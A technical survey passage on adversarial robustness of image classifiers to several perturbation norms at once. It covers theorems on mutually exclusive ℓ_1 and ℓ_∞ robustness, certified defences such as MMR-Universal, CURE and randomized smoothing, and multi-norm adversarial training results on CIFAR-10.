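The result holds for any width and any starting point, as long as the training loss goes to zero. The harmful perturbation depends only on the training data, so it transfers between networks. This matches what is known about real networks, where one perturbation can fool a network on many images and adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

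The theorem's main restriction is on the size of the dataset. It allows only about d/3 training examples even when the inputs are orthogonal, and on the order of √d/log d when they are random. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger datasets if few enough examples lie exactly on the margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation changed the labels of almost all the examples even when there were many more examples than dimensions.

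These results are not evidence against adversarial training. In the orthogonal example, training against ℓ_2 attacks of radius 10 adds constraints that the two-unit network violates. If the loss under attack goes to zero and the attack finds the worst perturbations, the trained network must withstand attacks of that radius on every training point. However, Lyu and Zhu's theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss will go to zero, or that the network will be robust on new data or against a second attack norm.

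The activation function also affects robustness. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that when data form clusters with little correlation between them, clean training similarly produces a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that generalizes well but is vulnerable to small perturbations. A much more robust network of the same kind exists, but training does not find it. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) revisits this problem with a generalized ReLU activation, building on analyses of how hidden units align with the data during training. In experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with this activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

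## Proofs that robustness to one norm can rule out another

The convergence theorems describe the classifier that training finds when some classifier can withstand the attack. For some data and some pairs of attacks, no classifier can withstand both, regardless of its architecture or the amount of training data. Tramèr and Boneh proved this with a dataset simple enough to analyse by hand.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

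The data have the same form as in the non-linear example that Tramèr and Boneh use to separate the union and affine attackers, a model they take from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong entry x_0 equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak entries is normal with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

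One weak entry is almost useless for predicting the label. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, its mean is only 0.02. But the sum of the weak entries has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong entry, x_0, is right equally often. Then there are two sensible classifiers, one using only x_0 and the other using only the sum.

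The table gives their errors under an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 2η = 0.04 and an ℓ_1 attack of radius 2.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ_∞, 0.04 | ℓ_1, 2 | Average over the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign of x_0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 51.1% |
| sign of the weak sum | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ℓ_∞ attacker can barely move x_0, but it can shift all 10,000 weak entries at once and lower their sum by 400. The ℓ_1 attacker can push x_0 past zero but can lower the sum by only 2. The classifier that uses x_0 therefore withstands only the ℓ_∞ attack, and the one that uses the sum withstands only the ℓ_1 attack. Averaged over the two attacks, neither is more accurate than a classifier that ignores its input.

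### The theorem and its proof

Two perturbation types are mutually exclusive if no classifier has an average risk below that of guessing, which is 1/2 for two classes. Tramèr and Boneh write the threshold as 1/C for C classes, but guessing has a risk of 1 − 1/C, so the two match only when C is 2. They prove (Theorem 1) that on this data an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 2η and an ℓ_1 attack of radius 2 are mutually exclusive.

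The proof uses one fixed perturbation for each attack:

- The ℓ_∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak entry. The mean of each moves from yη to −yη, so the weak entries now look like those of the other class.
- The ℓ_1 attacker subtracts 2x_0 from the strong entry, which turns x_0 into −x_0. The strong entry now looks like that of the other class.

Let A be the distribution in which the strong entry looks like class +1 and the weak entries like class −1, and let B be the reverse. The ℓ_∞ attack turns class +1 into A and class −1 into B. The ℓ_1 attack turns class +1 into B and class −1 into A. For any classifier f, let a be the probability that it outputs +1 on A, and b the probability that it outputs +1 on B. Its accuracy under the two attacks is

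$$\text{ℓ}_\infty:\ \tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-b)\qquad\qquad \text{ℓ}_1:\ \tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-a)$$

These add up to 1, so the average accuracy is 1/2. An attacker who chooses the worst perturbation in each ball causes at least as much error, so the average risk and the union risk are both at least 1/2.

Neither perturbation depends on f, so the attacker needs no access to the classifier. The conclusion holds for any values of p_0 and α, even when p_0 = 1 and the strong entry gives the label perfectly.

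The proof also limits the defence proposed by Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, a pipeline that predicts the type of attack and then passes the input to a classifier trained against that type. On a toy task, they show that examples from different perturbation types follow different distributions, so the types can be distinguished, and that the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the two stages. In Theorem 1's setting, however, both attacks produce an equal mixture of A and B, so an attacked input gives no information about which attack produced it. The bound also covers the pipeline directly, because the pipeline as a whole is a classifier f.

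### Other norms, rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms. Reversing the strong entry costs 2 in every norm. Reversing the weak entries takes a perturbation with d entries of size 2η, whose ℓ_q length is

$$2\alpha\,d^{\,1/q-1/2}$$

The ℓ_q length of the perturbation that reverses the weak entries shrinks with the dimension d if q is above 2 and grows if q is below 2. The paper assigns the shrinking length to the wrong norm of the pair. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, the perturbation has length 0.4 in ℓ_4 and 40 in the dual norm, ℓ_{4/3}. Robustness to an ℓ_4 attack of radius 0.4 and robustness to an ℓ_{4/3} attack of radius 2 are therefore mutually exclusive.

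But the proof doesn't use duality, so it also covers other pairs. One example has α = 4, an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 2η and an ℓ_2 attack of radius 2. The strong entry still withstands the ℓ_∞ attack. The weak sum has a mean of four standard deviations, and the ℓ_2 attack can lower it by only two, so the sum's error under that attack is 2.3%. Each attack is easy to resist alone, but the same argument shows that the pair is mutually exclusive.

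Their second theorem replaces the ℓ_1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the image slightly. The strong entry is now normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and the spatial attacker can move it to any of N positions. A random move hides the strong entry among N weak ones, so the result has nearly the same distribution whether that entry favoured +1 or −1. The attacker can then undo the move as if the entry had favoured the other label. The average risk is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels, N is 49, and with α = 2 and at least 200 weak entries the numerical bound is about 42.5%. Separate classifiers, one for each attack, can get below 10%.

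Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, consider random shifts instead of the worst ones. In their variant, the means of the weak entries follow a pattern of plus and minus signs, which a shift misaligns. They prove that a classifier with accuracy 1 − r under ℓ_∞ attack has accuracy of at most

$$\frac{r\,p_0}{1-p_0}$$

on shifted inputs. They take this to mean that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high, but the bound is much weaker than mutual exclusion. Their shifts leave x_0 in place, so the sign of x_0 has accuracy p_0 under both. If p_0 is 95%, one classifier gets 95% on each, and the theorem only restricts attempts to do better than that.

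### A gap between the union and affine attackers

Theorem 1 needs an ℓ_∞ radius of at least 2η and an ℓ_1 radius of at least 2, because each attack has to reverse its feature completely. The affine attacker needs less, because erasing both features is enough, as in the non-linear example. If the radii are sη and t, a share β of the budget on ℓ_∞ erases the weak means when βs ≥ 1, and the rest erases the strong entry when (1 − β)t ≥ 1. Some β satisfies both whenever

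$$\frac1s+\frac1t\le 1$$

The radii of Theorem 1, s = t = 2, are exactly on this line, and so are the radii in the non-linear example, s = 1.5 and t = 3. At those radii the ℓ_∞ attacker cannot reverse the weak entries, so a classifier robust to the union remains possible.

In that example α is 2, and the classifier that resists the union attacker is

$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

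Multiplied by the label, the weak part is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The strong part adds 3 when x_0 is right, and the clean accuracy is about 99%. The ℓ_∞ attack lowers the weak part by 6. The ℓ_1 attack changes the strong part from +3 to −3, also a loss of 6, and the rest of its budget has little effect. Under either attack, the classifier is right if the weak part was above about 3 before the attack, which happens 69% of the time.

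Tramèr and Boneh state that the union risk is at most 35% with 200 or more weak entries, but they calculate this as if the ℓ_1 attacker needed 2 units of perturbation to flip the sign of x_0, when slightly more than 1 is enough. The attacker can use the difference on the weak entries. The risk is then about 37.5% with 200 weak entries and falls to 35% at around 740. Both figures are well below 50%, so the separation from the affine attacker still holds.

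### How much depends on the radii

The theorem covers one family of distributions at particular radii, and the conflict weakens quickly at smaller radii. A result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) can be used to calculate how quickly. The paper considers two classes with normal distributions that differ only in the sign of their mean, and an attacker whose allowed perturbations form a convex, symmetric set. The attacker's best strategy is to shift the two classes toward each other. If the shift leaves each mean m standard deviations from the midpoint, the lowest possible error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds m, and a linear classifier achieves it.

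The affine attacker's set is convex and symmetric, so the result applies to the version of the model with a normally distributed strong entry. With α = 2 and a very large number of weak entries, the strong entry and the weak sum each have a mean two standard deviations from the midpoint.

| Radii (ℓ_∞, ℓ_1) | Lowest error, either attack alone | Lowest error, affine attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5η, 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
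| η, 1 | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 1.5η, 1.5 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 2η, 2 | 2.3% | 50% |

In the second row, for example, the attacker spends half the budget on each feature and leaves one standard deviation in each, or √2 in total. The optimal classifiers are linear, so they do equally well against the union attacker, although a non-linear classifier might do better against it. Resisting both attacks lowers accuracy by a few points at half the radii of Theorem 1 and hardly at all at a quarter of them.

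This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the results on separable data, where both margins are positive. With p_0 = 1, Tramèr and Boneh's data are separable. The classes are 2 apart in the strong entry, x_0, and the sign of x_0 has a margin of 1 in every norm, so it withstands all ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ perturbations smaller than 1. The ℓ_1 radius in the theorem is twice that margin. More generally, if two classes are a positive distance apart in one norm, they are a positive distance apart in all of them, so a classifier can resist perturbations in every norm at once if the radii are small enough.

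On separable data a milder conflict can remain, in which the best boundary for one norm is poor for another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with two classes on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 3 and the dimension is about 1,000, the best ℓ_2 boundary is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The boundary equidistant from the classes in ℓ_∞ comes within 0.087 of the inner sphere in ℓ_2 distance. They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms.

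That is true of some datasets, such as the single point (2, 1) with a linear classifier, but not of this one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure robustness by the smallest distance from the data to the boundary. Along the diagonals, where all coordinates have equal size, the two spheres are only 2/√1001 ≈ 0.063 apart in ℓ_∞, so no boundary can be more than 0.032 from both in that norm. The sphere of radius 2 achieves this distance, so it is optimal in both norms. The example shows that choosing a boundary for ℓ_∞ alone can ruin its ℓ_2 robustness, though in this case the loss was avoidable.

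### What would settle the question for real data

Whether a conflict is unavoidable depends on how much of the two classes an attacker can make indistinguishable. Bhagoji and colleagues gave an exact formula for the lowest possible error. Two inputs from different classes form a conflicting pair if the attacker can move both to the same point, so a classifier can get at most one of them right. If the classes are equally common, and matching inputs across them to form as many conflicting pairs as possible covers a share m of each class, the lowest possible error of any classifier is m/2.

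For a finite dataset, the formula follows from a classical theorem about matchings, which here are sets of conflicting pairs that share no inputs. The largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from every conflicting pair. The best classifier errs only on the inputs in that smallest set. With 100 images in each of two classes and a largest matching of 30 pairs, the lowest error is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

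The formula allows any closed set of perturbations around each input, so it covers a union of balls. With an ℓ_1 and an ℓ_∞ ball, there is a new kind of conflict, in which the attacker moves one input with ℓ_1 and the other with ℓ_∞. If v is the difference between the inputs, the ℓ_∞ perturbation can close up to ε_∞ of the gap in each entry, and the ℓ_1 perturbation has to close the rest. The pair conflicts when

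$$\sum_j \max\big(|v_j|-\varepsilon_\infty,\,0\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon_1$$

In Tramèr and Boneh's model, every input is in one of these mixed conflicts. Each input of class +1 is paired with an input of class −1 that has the opposite strong entry and weak entries lower by 2η, so m is 1 and the lowest possible error is 50%.

With more than two classes, matching pairs isn't enough. Suppose there are three images, each from a different class. If the attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three, a randomized classifier can be right half the time on each. If the attacker can move all three to one point, the classifier can be right at most a third of the time on average. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) handles such cases with a linear program, for any dataset and attacker.

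Mixed conflicts seem rare among real photographs. On CIFAR-10, with the usual radii of 8/255 in ℓ_∞ and 12 in ℓ_1, two images can conflict only if they differ by at most nine brightness steps per entry on average. Bhagoji and colleagues ran their matching for one norm at a time, on 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classes were very well separated in ℓ_∞. In ℓ_2, trained networks had clearly higher error than the theoretical minimum, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of about 1.5. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that four image datasets were separated by far more than typical attack radii, and proved that such separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but it also treated one distance at a time.

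However, a sample can't establish the lowest possible error for the whole distribution. Two random inputs of opposite classes from Tramèr and Boneh's model, with 10,000 weak entries, differ by about 1.1 in each weak entry. The sum in the test above is then around 11,000, compared with an ℓ_1 radius of 2. Any sample of realistic size would therefore contain no conflicts, and the matching would give a lowest error of zero, even though no classifier beats guessing on this problem. The true lowest error depends on the overlap in the whole distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

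Human vision is better evidence. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites it as proof that accurate, robust classifiers exist for many tasks, because small perturbations don't affect what people see. The same reasoning extends to several norms. If people can still name the object whether an attacker shifts every entry by eight steps or changes twelve entries completely, then robustness to one of these attacks does not rule out robustness to the other on such images.

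Some later work uses the phrase more loosely. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply it to attacks for which improving robustness to one reduces robustness to the other under fixed training conditions. Their theorem bounds how far the parameters can move when training switches from one attack to another before the average risk may rise. This result concerns the path training takes, and a better method might avoid the conflict. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) splits the union error into the error under one attack plus the share of inputs that only the other attack defeats. This split holds for every classifier, so a large second term doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

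Even where a robust classifier exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that for any dataset size there is a family of distributions on which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no method can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust from that much data. The robust classifier in the proof depends only on the signs of large entries, which small perturbations can't change, but the dataset is too small to learn how those signs determine the label. A network may therefore fail against a union of norms because it had too little training data, even if a single classifier could resist both attacks.

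## Certificates that cover every norm

A certificate proves that no perturbation in a stated set changes the label a given network assigns to a given input. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better one may still succeed.

Most certificates cover a single norm ball. Croce and Hein showed that if a network keeps its label throughout an ℓ_1 ball of radius ε_1 and an ℓ_∞ ball of radius ε_∞ around an image, and neither ball contains the other, then it also has a guarantee in every norm between ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞. The size of that guarantee depends heavily on whether the network is affine near the image, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of the image's entries plus constants.

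### The largest ball inside the union

To escape both balls, a perturbation needs at least one entry larger than ε_∞ and a total change larger than ε_1. The shortest such perturbation in an ℓ_q norm changes one entry by ε_∞ and spreads the rest of the ℓ_1 length evenly over the other d − 1 entries. The largest ℓ_q ball inside the union therefore has radius

$$\Big(\varepsilon_\infty^{\,q}+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^q}{(d-1)^{q-1}}\Big)^{1/q}$$

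An MNIST image has d = 784 entries. With ε_1 = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.1, the perturbation changes one entry by 0.1 and the other 783 by about 0.001 each, so its ℓ_2 length is 0.105. The ℓ_∞ guarantee alone gives an ℓ_2 radius of 0.1, so the ℓ_1 guarantee adds only about 0.005.

This happens because the dimension is high. The 783 small changes add 0.9 to the ℓ_1 length, but their own ℓ_2 length is only 0.03. If the same 0.9 were spread over more entries, that ℓ_2 length would be even smaller, and the radius would shrink toward ε_∞.

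### The largest ball inside the convex hull

An affine classifier does much better. For each rival class, the inputs on which the correct class scores higher form a half-space. A half-space that contains both balls also contains every line segment between them, so it contains the convex hull of their union, which is everything the affine attacker can reach. The largest ℓ_q ball inside the hull has radius

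$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{(k+\alpha^p)^{1/p}}$$

where ℓ_p is the dual norm, k is the whole part of ε_1/ε_∞ and α is the fraction left over.

Croce and Hein prove this by working out the faces of the hull, but the attacker's penalties give a shorter proof. An ℓ_q ball of radius r fits inside the hull exactly when it never lowers a linear score by more than the worse of the two original balls does:

$$r\,\|\theta\|_p\ \le\ \max\big(\varepsilon_1\|\theta\|_\infty,\ \varepsilon_\infty\|\theta\|_1\big)\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

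If θ is scaled so that the right side is 1, no weight can exceed 1/ε_1, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1/ε_∞. The tightest case is the θ with the largest ℓ_p norm, which concentrates the weight as much as these limits allow. It has k weights of 1/ε_1, one of α/ε_1, and zeros everywhere else. Substituting this θ into the inequality gives the formula.

The formula does not contain d because this worst θ has only about ε_1/ε_∞ nonzero entries, whatever the size of the image. In the MNIST example, it has ten equal weights and 774 zeros. The ℓ_2 radius is 1/√10, or 0.316, about three times the radius from the union. Whenever ε_1/ε_∞ is a whole number, the ℓ_2 radius is √(ε_1ε_∞).

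The table gives the guaranteed ℓ_2 radius for three pairs of balls. The "separate balls" column uses only the better of the two guarantees.

| Dataset and radii | Separate balls | Union | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε_1 = 1, ε_∞ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10, ε_1 = 2, ε_∞ = 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10, ε_1 = 12, ε_∞ = 8/255 | 0.216 | 0.218 | 0.614 |

The last row uses the CIFAR-10 radii from earlier sections, where the ℓ_2 radius was 0.5. That ℓ_2 ball lies inside the hull but extends beyond the union. An ℓ_2 attack of radius 0.5 therefore adds nothing to the threat from the other two balls if the classifier is affine, but it can add to the threat for a general network.

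Croce and Hein also calculate that the hull's advantage over the union is greatest when ε_1/ε_∞ is √d. At that ratio, the hull's ℓ_2 radius is about 3.8 times the union's for MNIST and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10.

### Affine regions of a ReLU network

ReLU networks are piecewise affine. Each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and so does the whole network. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and each side lies on a hyperplane where some unit's input is zero.

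A single pass through the network at an image x gives the weights of every unit's input within the region. The distance formula for linear classifiers then gives the distance from x to each of these hyperplanes. It also gives the distance to each decision hyperplane, where a rival class would tie with the correct one if the network stayed affine. Let B be the distance to the nearest region hyperplane and D the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane. For a correctly classified image, there are two cases:

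- If D is at most B, the attacker reaches the decision boundary before any unit switches, so D is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example (ignoring limits on pixel values).
- If B is smaller, the network can behave differently beyond the region, and the certificate is only B.

This certificate for one norm comes from earlier work by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein. To extend it, Croce and Hein compute the smaller of B and D separately for ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞. No hyperplane of either kind enters the two balls with these radii, so none enters their convex hull. The hull formula then gives a certificate for every ℓ_p norm between ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞.

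The theorem isn't needed to certify a finished network in ℓ_2, since computing the ℓ_2 distances directly gives a certificate at least as good. It is more useful in training, because moving the hyperplanes away in ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ also moves them away in all the norms between.

### Training with MMR-Universal

MMR-Universal is a penalty that Croce and Hein add to the ordinary training loss to push the hyperplanes away. A hyperplane at distances d_1 and d_∞ from a training image contributes

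$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)$$

A hyperplane contributes nothing once it is at least γ_1 away in ℓ_1 and γ_∞ away in ℓ_∞. The constants λ_1 and λ_∞ weight the two norms. Decision distances count as negative when the image is misclassified, which increases the penalty for mistakes.

The penalty averages over all the decision hyperplanes but only the closest region hyperplanes. The number of region hyperplanes included starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and falls to 5% by the end of training. Moving only the closest one would be slow, because hundreds of others may be almost as close. It would also have less effect on neighboring regions, which matter because the radii in the experiments usually extend beyond a single region.

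Croce and Hein therefore measure their results with two existing verifiers whose guarantees, unlike the region certificate, can extend beyond the region. Wong and Kolter's verifier works in all three norms, but its bounds are often loose. The verifier by Tjeng and colleagues can be exact but is practical only for ℓ_∞. Both work less well when many units might switch within the ball, and MMR-Universal reduces the number of such units.

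Certified union accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifiers rule out adversarial examples in every ball. The next table gives it for the ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ balls, on 1,000 test images per dataset. The networks are small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The "under attack" column is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under every attack tried. The last column is the best certified result from any network trained for only one norm.

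| Dataset | Radii (ℓ_1, ℓ_2, ℓ_∞) | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Best single-norm, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so the true union accuracy is known almost exactly. The larger gap on MNIST comes from the ℓ_1 ball. The verifier couldn't certify 20.8% of images against ℓ_1 perturbations, although ℓ_1 attacks fooled the network on only 6.4%.

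The near-zero figures in the last column mostly reflect the limits of the verifiers. Wong and Kolter's training method for ℓ_∞ gave an MNIST network with 95.6% certified ℓ_∞ accuracy and no certified ℓ_1 accuracy, yet ℓ_1 attacks fooled it on just 3.6% of images, so it may well be robust in ℓ_1. On CIFAR-10, one network trained for ℓ_∞ alone kept 49.2% accuracy under all the attacks, against 36.2% for MMR-Universal. At these small radii, the single-norm network would have been the better choice for someone worried only about known attacks.

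The traffic-sign result is stronger because MMR-Universal's certified accuracy of 47.6% is higher than the accuracy under attack of every single-norm network, the best of which kept 42.4%. MMR-Universal is therefore provably more robust than all of them against this union. Adversarial training on all three norms kept 54.8% under attack, but none of that could be certified.

On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal reaches 53.0% clean accuracy, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training with the same architecture. Most of this loss comes from making the network certifiable at all, since networks trained to be certifiable in only one norm reached 59% to 65%.

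The hull formula also contributes less to these results than the phrase "all ℓ_p norms" suggests. It motivates the penalty and was used to help choose the radii (on CIFAR-10 it gives an ℓ_2 radius of 0.125, and the test used 0.1). But when the ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ balls extend beyond one affine region, only the weaker union formula applies. The ℓ_2 results in the table depend on separate ℓ_2 verification.

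### Training on bounds for ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞

Certified training has since moved to larger networks, mostly through interval bounds. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values each image entry can have under attack and computes the resulting range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 on two entries that can each change by up to 0.1, its weighted sum can change by up to 0.3. The image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

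These ranges are safe but loose. The calculation at each layer assumes that all inputs can reach their worst values at once, even when no single perturbation can cause this. Training on the ranges makes them tighter but restricts the network and lowers clean accuracy. SABR, a method by Müller and colleagues, reduces the problem by finding an adversarial example in the ℓ_∞ ball and propagating only a small box around it. The training loss is then no longer a true worst case, so a separate verifier has to check the full ball after training.

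CURE, which Jiang and colleagues first posted in 2024, extends this approach to several norms. For ℓ_2, it searches for an adversarial example in a slightly shrunken ℓ_2 ball and bounds the network's outputs in a small region around that example. Each image has two losses, one for each norm. Some versions of CURE train on the sum of the two losses and others on the larger one.

A network trained for ℓ_∞ certificates had only 6.0% certified accuracy in ℓ_2, and one trained for ℓ_2 had none in ℓ_∞. CURE addresses this poor transfer with "bound alignment". When the network can be certified on an image in one norm, an extra loss term pulls the output bounds for the other norm toward those for the certified norm. This targets images on which only one of the two attacks succeeds. CURE also mixes in the part of the ordinary training update that points in the same direction as the certified update,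 to recover some useful learning from clean images.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* reports one union figure for CURE on each dataset, covering several radii: 32.0% for MNIST, 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for TinyImageNet. One accuracy can't describe several radii, so these are probably the largest gains over earlier certified training, in percentage points, rather than final accuracies. They can't be compared directly with the MMR-Universal figures, which cover different balls. The networks also became more robust to changes they had not trained on. The paper reports these CIFAR-10 improvements in the same way, as 6.8% for rotations and similar changes and 16.0% for altered image patches.

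Gains like these are hard to judge without knowing how much clean accuracy each method lost. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tuned each interval-based method across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Recent progress was much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally best at high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates. CURE builds on SABR, so some of CURE's advantage could depend on how well the competing methods were tuned.

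CURE (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) still seems to be the best published method for certified training against ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ together, but it has few competitors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, considers only ℓ_∞ attacks and describes this as standard for certified training.

A certificate for ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ also guarantees little against ℓ_1 perturbations. If ε_2 is the larger radius, changing one entry by slightly more than ε_2 gives a perturbation outside both balls and their convex hull, so the guaranteed ℓ_1 radius is only ε_2. At ε_2 = 0.5, this covers half the range of a single entry, whereas an ℓ_1 attacker with radius 12 can change twelve entries completely. Covering every ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 1 requires a separate ℓ_1 guarantee, as in MMR-Universal.

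### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. It doesn't need layer-by-layer bounds, so it works with networks of any size and design. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top label's share of the votes is at least s, the result can't change within an ℓ_2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(s), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5 and a share of 99%, the radius is 1.16. The share is estimated from a sample, usually of 100,000 copies, so each certificate has a chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%.

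Gaussian noise is best for ℓ_2 certificates and uniform noise for ℓ_1. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) take a vote under each type of noise. If the two labels agree, the combined classifier returns that label with the larger of the two radii in each norm. If only one vote is confident, the classifier returns that vote's label and radii. If the votes disagree, it abstains.

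Between the smaller and larger radii, the certificate guarantees only that the combined classifier won't return a wrong label, even if the vote shares are exact. The vote with the smaller radius may switch to a different label there, and the combined classifier would then abstain.

The gain is also modest. On CIFAR-10, with one of Nandi and colleagues' trained networks, adding the uniform vote raised the average certified ℓ_1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, counting misclassified images as zero. The average certified ℓ_2 radius stayed at 0.742, and clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.3%. These averages do not show how many images are certified in both norms at chosen radii.

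For ℓ_∞, the dimension again limits smoothing. An ℓ_2 radius of 0.742 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ_∞ radius of only 0.742/√3072, or about three brightness steps. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification but notes that ℓ_∞ radii are small for theoretical reasons. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the amount of noise across entries and improves the certificates for several norms and noise types. But "universal" here means that it works for each norm separately, and the best noise was still Laplace for ℓ_1 and Gaussian for ℓ_∞.

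### Norms below 1

The ℓ_q formula also makes sense for q between 0 and 1, although the result isn't a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality. These fractional "norms" are a softer version of counting changed pixels, since they are small when a few entries change completely and large when many entries change slightly. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives certificates for them.

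Their method hides the exact value of each entry from the network. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and shows the network only the limits of the bin that the entry falls in. It then averages the network's scores over many placements of the dividers. With bins of one fixed width, the chance that a change moves an entry into a different bin is proportional to the change, which gives an ℓ_1 certificate. Mixing bins of different widths can make this chance at most |δ_j|^q/a for a chosen constant a. The averaged scores then can't change by more than the sum of these chances, so the label is safe as long as

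$$\sum_j|\delta_j|^q\ \le\ \frac{a}{2}\times(\text{top score}-\text{runner-up score})$$

Image entries take only 256 values, so the method can replace random sampling with a fixed list of bin placements. The certificates are then exact, with no chance of error. Computing them at a = 18 takes 18,000 runs of the network per image, compared with the usual 100,000 for smoothing.

The certified radii allow only modest changes, although the numbers are large. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certify 42.3% of images at an ℓ_{1/2} radius of 40, with a clean accuracy of 60.4%. At this radius, the square roots of the changes can add up to √40, or about 6.3, so an attacker can change six entries completely or about 100 entries by one brightness step each. Converting the earlier ℓ_1 certificates to ℓ_{1/2} certifies only 28.7% of images at the same radius. On ImageNet, one network with over 50% clean accuracy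 has many certificates at ℓ_{1/2} radii close to 80, which allows about eight entries to change completely.

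## Experiments that train networks against several norms

Certified networks are small and lose a lot of clean accuracy, so most researchers who want robustness to several norms use adversarial training instead. Adversarial training gives no robustness guarantee, and the robustness measured afterwards depends on the strength of the test attacks. If a network has 47% union accuracy under a set of attacks, its true union accuracy is at most 47%.

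### Training on every attack

In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two most direct training rules. Both attack each training image separately in every norm. The "avg" rule, which targets the average risk, then trains on all the resulting adversarial examples with equal weight. The "max" rule, which targets the union risk, trains only on the example with the highest loss. If an image has a loss of 0.4 under an ℓ_∞ attack and 1.2 under an ℓ_1 attack, avg uses both examples and max uses only the second. With three norms, either rule takes about three times as much computation as training against one.

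They also needed a better ℓ_1 attack. The steepest ℓ_1 step changes a single entry, so a 20-step attack can change at most 20 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image. Their attack, SLIDE, spreads each step over the entries with the largest gradients. During training they varied the number of entries at random between about 15 and 600, because the network overfitted and did not become robust in general when the number was fixed.

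A wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radii of 4/255 in ℓ_∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ_1. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Trained on | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ_1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| both, avg | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

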